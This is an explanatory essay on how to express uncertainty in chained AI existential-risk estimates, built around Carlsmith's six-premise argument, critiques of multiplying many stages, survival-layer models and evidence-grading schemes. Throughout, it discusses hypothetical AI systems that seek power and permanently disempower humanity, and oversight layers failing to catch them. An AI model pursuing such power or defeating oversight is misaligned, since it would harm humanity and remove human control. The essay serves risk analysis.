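# Representing second-order uncertainty in decomposed AI risk estimates

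## What a decomposed AI risk estimate is and what its single number leaves out

A decomposed estimate is a probability calculated by splitting an outcome into steps and multiplying the probability of each step given the earlier ones. The method suits events that have never happened, such as an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), because there are no past cases to count. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or some other permanent loss. In public debate, the risk usually appears as one figure, a person's "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the term as shorthand for a best guess and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

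Decomposing an AI risk estimate shows the reasoning behind it, so a critic can accept four steps, reject the fifth and state how much they disagree with it. Multiplying the steps together hides some of this information. Some steps may rest on measurements and others on little more than judgement, but each enters the product as a single number, so a reader who sees only the result cannot tell which are which.

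### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another event happens. The usual notation is P(B | A), which means "the probability of B given A", and the definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of experts, experienced forecasters and the public, includes forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and at 2% if it is slow. To get an overall probability of catastrophe, the expert would also have to estimate how likely each pace of progress is.

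Rearranging the definition gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). The same step works for three events, or for any number, as Queen Mary University of London's *Chain rule* derives. The general form is

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

The chain rule holds whether or not events are independent, although people sometimes object that multiplying probabilities assumes independence. Teaching slides from the University of Washington describe the rule as multiplying the probability of each event conditioned on all the previous ones, and treat independence as a separate condition, under which P(A | B) equals P(A). Suppose that two colleagues share a car to work and each arrives late on one day in ten. The chance that both are late on a given day is 0.10 × 1, or 10%. The second factor is 1 because when one is late, the other is certain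 to be late too. Multiplying 0.10 × 0.10 would give 1%, which ignores this dependence. When using the chain rule, whoever supplies the numbers has to imagine at each step that all the earlier events have happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the chain rule to one route to catastrophe. The route runs through AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people. Joseph Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable system with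 a faulty objective would have an incentive to seek it.

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each supposes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Claim, in brief | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Product so far | Illustrative range (not Carlsmith's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| P2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 0.70 to 0.90 |
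| P3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| P4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| P5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 0.10 to 0.70 |
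| P6 | The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.90 to 1.00 |

The full product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

The figure for P5 shows how much the conditioning matters. In 2021, Carlsmith gave AI a 40% chance of disempowering humanity in a world where misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. On his numbers, the chance of disempowerment by this route, seen from 2021, was 5.4%. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the premises as unconditional claims. That makes little difference to how the argument is laid out, but multiplying unconditional probabilities would count the early steps twice. With 5.4% in place of 40% for P5, the product falls from 5.1% to 0.7%.

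Conditioning accounts for dependence between events but not between an assessor's errors. Someone who is too pessimistic about P3 is probably too pessimistic about P5 as well, and the two errors compound.

Carlsmith wrote that the numbers "should be held very lightly" and that the premises were not precise enough for a prediction market. He also listed three ways in which a long chain of premises can mislead: people may fail to imagine the earlier premises as true, extra premises tend to push the answer down, and the conclusion may come true by a route that the premises leave out. Because of these omitted routes, he regarded 5% as a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two. His more general doubts were that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and that he had discussed the subject mostly with people who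 already worried about it. When he put low and high values into all the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

### How the estimate changed

In a talk in March 2022, Carlsmith said that he had raised his numbers, "especially for premises two through five", and now put the risk somewhere above 10%. He added a similar note to the paper that May, and in a later, shorter version he again put the risk at "greater than 10%". He did not give new values for the separate premises in any of the three, and said in the talk that he had not really pinned them down.

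Many different changes of mind would produce the new total. Doubling P3 alone, from 40% to 80%, raises the product to 10.3%. Raising each of P2 to P5 by about a fifth, to 95%, 48%, 77% and 48%, gives roughly the same result. The second is closer to how Carlsmith described the change, but a critic would need to respond to the two quite differently, and readers can't tell them apart from the totals alone.

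A newer estimate shows that a change in the total can mislead readers about how much the author's view of the dangers has changed. The essay *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports a rise from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, roughly a factor of five. The product of its eleven component probabilities rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Most of the increase came because the author dropped or weakened several downward corrections that had been applied after the multiplication.

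Carlsmith's figures are out of date, especially P1, which AI progress by late 2026 has largely settled. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Setting P1 to 1 and leaving the other five probabilities unchanged raises the product from 5.1% to 7.9%, but that result is not yet a new forecast. Carlsmith chose the later values supposing that APS systems would arrive before 2070, and in discussing P3 he noted that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what such systems pursue. Early arrival removes much of that time, so an assessor working today would have to reconsider P3 and probably the premises after it.

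The worked example uses Carlsmith's 2021 figures, including 0.65 for P1, as its central values and adds a range around each, shown in the last column of the table. The ranges are illustrative and should not be cited as estimates. They did not come from Carlsmith or from any survey or interview. They are wide for P3 and P5 and narrow for P6 to imitate the common situation where an assessor feels much surer of some components than of others. An assessor can feel sure of a component without having much evidence for it. For example, Carlsmith gave P6 95% while remarking that he had not thought about it very much.

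### Randomness and ignorance

A probability of 40% expresses first-order uncertainty, uncertainty about whether the event will happen. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about what the probability should be, such as whether the 40% should be 10% or 70% instead.

Suppose thousands of tosses have shown that one coin is fair, while another has a bias, perhaps a strong one, towards an unknown side. A sensible person would give heads a probability of 50% for either coin. For the fair coin, this probability reflects randomness, and further study won't improve on it, whereas for the biased coin it reflects ignorance of which side the coin favours, which a few tosses would begin to reveal.

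Let *r* be the biased coin's long-run share of heads, and suppose that every value of *r* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. The probability of heads on the first toss is the average of *r*, which is 1/2. If each coin then lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 for the fair coin, but (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 3/4, for the biased one. Even before any tosses, the two coins have different probabilities for outcomes that involve more than one toss. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin. For the biased coin it is the average of *r*², which is 1/3. This is higher because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads.

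On the standard theory of rational choice, someone who would pay 50 pence for a chance to win £1 on a single toss of the fair coin should pay the same for a toss of the biased one. But a single number is not enough when there is time to gather evidence before acting, or when the same unknown quantity enters a calculation more than once. Both conditions hold for AI risk. Governments and companies can pay for research before they decide what to do, and one unknown, the difficulty of controlling what an AI system pursues, affects P3, P4 and P5. Some philosophers also doubt that one number can properly represent a belief about the biased coin at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys the alternatives they propose.

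### Three readings of second-order uncertainty

A person can be wrong about the biased coin's real bias, but it is less obvious what a probability of 40% for P3 could be wrong about. When a listener at the 2022 talk asked about the spread of his estimate, Carlsmith answered that error bars on subjective credences can be "a little weird". A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability, and people presumably have some idea of what they believe. A range of 0.10 to 0.70 around the 40% therefore needs an interpretation, and three are in use.

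On one reading, the range covers possible values of a real frequency or of a parameter in a model. The share of training runs that produce a system which deceives its testers would be such a frequency, and researchers could try to measure it. The permanent disempowerment of humanity can happen at most once, so it has no such frequency, and the analyst needs a model to give the parameter a meaning. Bates treats the overall risk this way in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk. The essay's single best estimate is about 1.6%, but Bates prefers to report that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That statement makes sense only if the level of risk differs between possible worlds and we do not know which world is ours.

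A range may instead describe what its author would come to believe after more evidence or more thought. Carlsmith notes, in a footnote about how to define existential catastrophe, that it sounds odd to be 50% confident that one's own credence is above 90%, but much less odd to be 50% confident that six months of thinking would take it above 90%. A person who expects further study to raise a probability, on average, ought to raise it already, so the possible later values, weighted by their likelihood, must average out to the present one. For example, someone who now gives P3 40% can consistently think that two years of research are equally likely to bring them to 10% or to 70%, since 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.40.

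Finally, the range may show how far experts differ. According to Carlsmith, some reviewers of his paper put the chance of doom by 2070 at 70% or 80%, and others at something very low. Groups also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, by 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) 70%, and the general public 35%. Disagreement of this kind is easy to measure, but it can be a poor proxy for second-order uncertainty in general. Ten experts who have read the same few papers may agree closely on a number with hardly any evidence behind it. Two well-informed people may also differ only because they understand a premise differently, a possibility Carlsmith raises about his own premises.

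His estimate also varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient at the time. This variation does not fit neatly into any of the three readings. It suggests that the 5% was only loosely constrained, but it does not show which of the six premises was responsible.

Carlsmith's six probabilities do not show how much evidence supports each of them. P1 and P4, for example, are both 65%. The figure for P1 drew on several investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, while the figure for P4 came from reasoning about how companies and governments would respond to early accidents with a kind of system that did not yet exist. In the multiplication the two are interchangeable. If someone had found ten times as much evidence for P4, and all of it had confirmed the 65%, the product would still have been 5.1%. Anyone who has to act on that figure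 or criticise it needs to know whether it rests on well-supported components or weakly supported ones, and the multiplication does not show this.

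## Checking the structure before putting uncertainty on the parts

Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the steps and their arrangement are right. A range on a component deals with a different doubt, about the number given to one step. Carlsmith's product is the probability that all six of his premises are true, and no range on the six can turn it into the probability of something else. Call that event S, and let X be an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Since S includes the catastrophe,

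P(X) = P(S) + P(X and not S).

Putting ranges on P1 to P6 spreads out the first term, but it can't supply a missing second term, however wide the ranges are. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even though there was no strong incentive to. P2 would then be false, and the product leaves out that scenario.

Wide ranges can even hide the fault. If the omitted routes add four percentage points to the risk, a reported range of 1% to 15% would still contain the corrected figure, so nobody would notice the omission. An analyst who then asked which component contributes most to the spread would name P3 or P5 and might recommend research on the wrong question.

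*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that both the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios and the values of their parameters are contested, and that analysts usually convey this through narrative or by exploring several scenarios. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes a definition of "deep uncertainty" by Lempert and colleagues that lists not knowing which model is appropriate separately from not knowing what probabilities to put on its parameters.

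### Conjunctive and disjunctive framing

In a conjunctive model, the outcome happens only if several conditions all hold, while in a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough. The wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's six premises as its conjunctive example. Its disjunctive example is a 2022 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thinks catastrophe is likely.

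A model can also include both conditions that must occur together and alternatives. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) does this with fault trees, a tool from engineering, to map how a superintelligent system might seize control from humanity. A fault tree joins the conditions with "and" gates and the alternatives with "or" gates. Probabilities at an "and" gate combine by the chain rule. For an "or" gate with two inputs, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

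Any conjunctive model of catastrophe is also a disjunctive model of survival. If catastrophe by Carlsmith's route requires all six premises to be true, then one false premise is enough to avoid it. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but people may give inconsistent probabilities when asked about each.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6% (0.5⁶). By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

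Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, multiplies their probabilities and presents the small result as a finding. He says people multiply unconditional probabilities, or don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the early stages succeeding. They also forget that some stages can be bypassed. And they tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so adding stages lowers the answer, which gives anyone who wants a low answer a reason to add more. Silver's sixth stage was bypassed because, as the wiki article *multiple stage fallacy* notes, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight.

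The example is less damaging to Silver than it looks. If he had given the last two stages a combined probability of 74% and left the first four at 50% each, his estimate would have been 4.6% instead of 1.6%, nearly three times as high but still a forecast that Trump would lose. His estimate was low mostly because of the early stages, and for those, hindsight shows only that an event he thought unlikely happened.

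Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because one route was far likelier than the rest, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter added that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Another defended Yudkowsky, pointing out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, cryonics would probably have become a large and competent industry, so the later steps should also be much more likely to succeed. Making such an adjustment for each of some thirty steps is hard.

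### Soares's review of Carlsmith

*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies, raises the same objection. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for the six-premise argument and 12.5% for a three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean, and Soares worried that the 5% came mostly from the format.

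He also tried both versions on himself. With three premises he chose 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With six he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had suspected beforehand that the longer list would give a lower number. One person's quick guesses are weak evidence of a general bias, but they show that it can affect someone who is watching for it.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by restating his premises as claims about how things go well. Soares answered that this only turned a conjunction into a disjunction. If any one of *n* things would save us, giving each a probability near 50% pushes the chance of survival towards (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, or 63/64 for six steps. He thought the proper comparison was with a conjunctive account of survival. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem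 is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent and safety-conscious. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he did not offer as his own views, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, so the 22.5% leaves out routes to survival just as his own 5% leaves out routes to catastrophe. He also thought that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. The claim that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be broken into parts whose probabilities are multiplied. If one underlying factor drives most of an argument's steps, the argument should be rearranged to make that factor a separate premise.

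### What honest conditionals require

The chain rule is an identity, so the number of steps does not bias an estimate if the conditional probabilities are right. If an assessor splits P5, estimated at 40%, into two steps, the new probabilities must multiply to 40%, which means about 63% each if they are equal. If the assessor gives neither step more than 50%, they have lowered P5 to at most 25%, perhaps without noticing.

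Conditioning is hardest when two steps share a cause that the chain does not mention. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that this has no bearing on P1 to P3. Suppose also that P4, the trillion dollars of damage, is 90% likely if progress is fast and 40% if it is slow, which averages to Carlsmith's 65%, and that P5, permanent disempowerment given that damage, is 70% likely if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. An assessor who still treats fast and slow progress as equally likely will average the last two figures and write 40% for P5. But the damage is evidence of fast progress, and raises its probability to 0.45/0.65, or 69%. P5 should therefore be 0.69 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.10, or about 52%, which raises the whole product from 5.1% to 6.6%. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking of revising P5 on related grounds, since worlds with a trillion dollars of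 damage may overlap heavily with worlds of full disempowerment.

The wording of a step can also obscure how many people could make a mistake. Survival requires that no developer anywhere deploys a system that takes over, for decades, but a reader of P4 may picture one company deciding whether to deploy one system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of a disastrous deployment, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With thirty developers it would be 96%. Real developers copy one another's methods and precautions, so the chances would not be independent, but an assessor who imagines a single typical developer will still tend to estimate too low a probability.

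*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that disjunctive estimates can be biased in the opposite direction, making an event look too likely. This happens when a writer lists many mutually exclusive ways for the event to happen, overestimates each one slightly and adds them up. Eight routes at 5% each add up to 40%. If each deserved 2%, the total would be 16%, yet few readers would object to any single 5%. TFD, the paper's pseudonymous author, rarely sees anyone do the sum explicitly. More often, a writer just says that the case for something "is disjunctive", and the reader inflates the total without any figures to check.

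### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from the ways in which humanity might survive. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
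- Oversight: we can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They treat these as layers of protection, as in the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, where harm occurs only if it passes through a hole in every slice. Applying the chain rule to each layer's chance of failing then gives the probability of destruction. They compare this to tossing up to four coins of unknown bias, where a single head saves humanity and each tail leads to the next toss.

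The table shows the survival chances they give to five imaginary assessors, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

| Assessor | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 21.6% |
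| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 65.6% |

They also consider someone who can say only that each layer has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, and they print the resulting risk as roughly 24% to 81%. The upper figure is right, since 0.95⁴ is 81%. The lower one should be 0.75⁴, which is 32%. (The printed 24% is what five layers would give.)

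From these cases, Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%. Someone who thinks the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us must think that, if both fail, alignment and oversight together have at least a 75% chance of doing so to keep the total risk under 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties facing each story make such confidence unreasonable.

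The model starts from survival, but like Carlsmith's it treats destruction as conjunctive. Four failures must all occur, so an assessor who gives each one a 50% chance gets 1 in 16, or 6.25%, the same as the moderate optimist. Soares's complaint about middling numbers therefore applies here too. At each step, however, the reader has to say how things will go right, whereas Carlsmith's reader has to be persuaded that something goes wrong. The authors intend this shift in the burden of proof. Their totals cannot be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5.1%, because they cover thousands of years and include people misusing AI as well as AI systems seeking power for themselves.

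### Overlapping layers and unknown ones

Grossi (2025) accepts the formula in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, but doubts that an uninformed assessor should answer 50% at every layer. The best tools for overseeing powerful AI will probably be other AI systems, which help only if they are aligned. Suppose half of oversight's 50% chance of success depends on such tools. Once alignment has failed, that half is lost, so the chance drops to 25% and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is a 50% increase. If another share of oversight's chance depends on a successful research ban, only a third of the original 50% remains after the earlier failures, and the risk becomes 10.4%.

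These figures depend on dividing probability evenly among however many kinds of oversight one lists, a principle that Grossi acknowledges is controversial. They are better read as showing that two people with the same lack of information can reach 6.25% and 10.4% because one broke down the last layer further. An assessor who had vividly pictured failed alignment when judging oversight might have reached the higher figure without the extra categories.

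Grossi then turns to two kinds of uncertainty that the model does not represent. The first, state-space uncertainty, is doubt about whether the list of possibilities is complete. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an extra layer for "other survival stories" could deal with it. Grossi objects that nobody can calibrate such a layer. If the layer is given a 50% chance, it halves the risk to 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. We also don't know how an unknown story would interact with the known ones. He concludes that we probably cannot give the risk a number, or even a range, without assuming something about what the extra layer contains.

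That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The drop to 0.39% comes from giving every newly discovered story a 50% chance of saving humanity, which is very generous for ideas nobody has thought of yet. An assessor can still follow the suggestion to give a conditional answer by publishing the total for several values of the catch-all. The estimate will be too high if it omits a survival story and too low if it omits a route to catastrophe.

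Option uncertainty is doubt about what an action will lead to. In the survival model, a research ban either works or fails, and failure passes the problem to the next layer. Grossi points out that a failed attempt could weaken the later layers. One might argue that nuclear research lost funding after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that the world kept using older, less safe reactors. A ban on AI research that broke down might likewise leave humanity with outdated methods for overseeing a powerful system. The probability of oversight "given that the ban failed" therefore combines cases where nobody attempted a ban with cases where a ban collapsed. The chain rule allows this, but a government deciding whether to attempt a ban needs the two cases separately.

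### The chance that the argument is flawed

An assessor who has corrected every fault they can find may still have missed one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated risk is really the probability of the event given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. If A means "the argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

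Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

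In the worked example, suppose an assessor thinks Carlsmith's chain is 80% likely to be sound and would put the risk at 10% if it is not. The total is then 0.80 × 5.1% + 0.20 × 10%, or 6.1%. The 80% and 10% are only illustrative, and the total depends a good deal on the 10%. Using 1% instead would give a total of 4.3%, and using 30% would give 10.1%.

Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters most for very small estimates and can be negligible for moderate ones, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That comparison assumes a very small chance that the argument is wrong. Few people would be 99.9% confident in an argument about unprecedented technology, so here the correction can be a percentage point or more. Its direction is also less certain than in their one-in-a-billion example, where almost any fallback figure would be higher. A sceptic who rejects Carlsmith's reasoning may well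 fall back on a figure below 5%.

To estimate P(A), they suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For Carlsmith, the theory is roughly that capable systems with faulty objectives have an incentive to seek power, and the model is the six premises. Multiplying 90% for the theory, 90% for the model if the theory is adequate, and 99% for the arithmetic gives a P(A) of about 80%. The arithmetic is worth checking too. They cite a survey of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found about 11% of statistical results to be flawed, mostly through rounding and transcription, and both the survival-stories paper and Grossi's reply contain simple arithmetic errors.

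### Checks to run before adding ranges

An "other paths" term adds the risk that the first equation leaves out. Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe if at least one of the six premises is false. The total is then 5.1% + 94.9% × *q*. Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for omitted power-seeking routes corresponds to a *q* of about 1% to 2%. If *q* is above 5.4%, more than half of the risk lies outside the six premises, and ranges on the premises cover less than half of it. Carlsmith told Soares that he did not think omitted routes accounted for that much of the risk from power-seeking AI.

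The size of *q* depends on the question being asked. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate autonomous misalignment from harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and warn that a single universal multiplication would obscure the differences between them. An estimate of "risk from AI" has to cover all of these, so some will need their own chains, built so that the same catastrophe isn't counted twice. Double counting is also possible in the flawed-argument formula. Doubt about a missing route should go in either *q* or P(not A), because entering it in both inflates the total.

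Assessors can check their estimates by asking whether they believe the implied probability that each premise is the first to fail. Carlsmith's figures imply 35% for P1, 13% for P2, 31% for P3, 7% for P4, 8% for P5 and 0.3% for P6. The 35% is the chance that nobody can feasibly build APS systems by 2070, an estimate that recent progress has made very hard to defend.

It also helps to write a conjunctive account of survival, as Soares proposed, and add its probability to that of the catastrophe chain. Soares's illustrative 22.5% and Carlsmith's 5.1% leave 72% of the probability outside both accounts. Whoever produces the estimate should be able to say how much of that remainder ends badly.

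Finally, the assessor can merge or split steps and see whether the total changes. If the first three premises hold, P4 and P5 together imply a 26% chance that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage and then permanently disempower humanity. The assessor should estimate that combined probability directly, preferably some days later, or ask a colleague who has not seen the 26% figure. If the direct estimate is 40%, the total becomes 7.9%. Carlsmith's three-premise version gave about 5%, the same as his six-premise one. That is mildly reassuring, although he knew one total when he chose the numbers for the other. If the versions still disagree after further thought, the assessor should report both totals, because a range on any single premise would not show the disagreement.

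## Grading the evidence behind each component

An evidence annotation is a label or score for the quality of the evidence behind a component. If each premise had one, a reader could see at once that Carlsmith's 65% for P1 and his 65% for P4 differ in how well they are supported.

### Probability and the weight of evidence

John Maynard Keynes separated these two properties in *The Weight of Arguments* (1978), a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (first published in 1921). A probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may therefore raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. If fifty experiments split in the same proportion as an earlier five, P3 would stay at 40% but have more weight behind it.

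The width of a range cannot serve as a grade for the evidence behind it, because more evidence can widen the range. Suppose an assessor expects researchers to need 10 to 15 years to learn how to control what AI systems pursue. A new result then shows that either a known method will work within 5 years or the problem needs a new theory, which would take 30. The assessor now has more evidence but a wider range.

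Keynes remained uncertain how important weight was, and thought that the weights of two arguments could be compared only in certain cases, most clearly when one body of evidence contains everything in the other and something more. The evidence for P1 and the evidence for P5 are not related in that way. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, points out that there is no accepted formula for weight and defends one based on how imprecise a probability is. Working schemes rely instead on people judging the evidence against written criteria.

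### The IPCC's confidence scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments. Its scheme for stating confidence comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for two workshops still cites that note as the source of its confidence statements.

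A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then rates agreement as low, medium or high, and uses the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence should increase with evidence and agreement, but no formula links them, and two teams may give different levels to the same pair of ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports the two ratings without a confidence level. In every case it writes a "traceable account" of its reasons.

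Probability has its own scale, on which "likely" means 66% to 100%, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to read confidence as a probability. They also tell authors to grade a conditional finding separately from the finding it depends on, which suits a chain of premises well. However, they allow authors to give a probability for an event only where confidence is high or very high, and this rule works badly for such a chain. An IPCC team following it would probably have stopped Carlsmith's calculation at P3, which would have shown readers where the evidence became too weak but left them without an overall estimate.

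IPCC authors differ in how they use the scale. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked authors what confidence level they would assign to various pairs of evidence and agreement ratings. Their answers depended more on evidence than on agreement. When the evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% declined to give any level, compared with 3% when both were high. Kause and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, which loses Keynes's distinction. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence statements often rest on expert judgement without a process that others could repeat.

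### GRADE in medicine

Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) describes a simplified version in which randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies start at low. *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) lists the main things a reviewer then considers: risk of bias, consistency, precision, directness and publication bias. Evidence is indirect if, for example, a trial measured blood pressure when the question was about deaths. Reviewers can also raise a grade, for instance when non-randomised studies show a very large effect.

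There is better evidence on agreement between raters for GRADE than for the IPCC scale. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), 25 people rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability between two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among students of research methods, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the group that develops GRADE. With four raters, it reached about 0.8. Reliability did not improve when pairs discussed their ratings and agreed on one.

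Hartling and colleagues found weaker agreement between raters when they applied GRADE to three of their own reviews. They measured it with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for overall quality was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis and 0.18 in one on pain relief after hip fracture. They could not calculate kappa for the third review, but its two raters agreed on 58% of the overall grades. All the raters had experience with systematic reviews, but Mustafa's had completed two training exercises first, which may explain part of the gap.

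Hartling and colleagues describe a dispute among reviewers that would matter a good deal for AI risk. Some reviewers thought that any evidence, even one study, earned a "low", and that "very low" was for questions with no evidence. Much of the evidence for P3 to P6 would fall on the boundary between those two grades. An experiment on present-day AI systems might start with a high grade, but reviewers would have to mark it down for indirectness, because P5 concerns systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Under GRADE, most of the chain would probably rate "low" or "very low".

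### Pedigree, confidence and strength of knowledge

NUSAP offers finer distinctions. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set it out in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, which they wanted to accompany a published figure. The pedigree records how the figure was produced, and users score it on a matrix whose criteria vary with the application. A common version, which Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues used in 2005 to examine an energy model, is roughly as follows.

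| Score | Proxy: fit between what was measured and what is wanted | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The quantity itself | Large sample of direct measurements | Best available practice | Independent measurements of the same quantity |
| 3 | Good fit | Small sample of direct measurements | Reliable and widely accepted | Independent measurements of a related quantity |
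| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, but experts differ on its reliability | Measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak and indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

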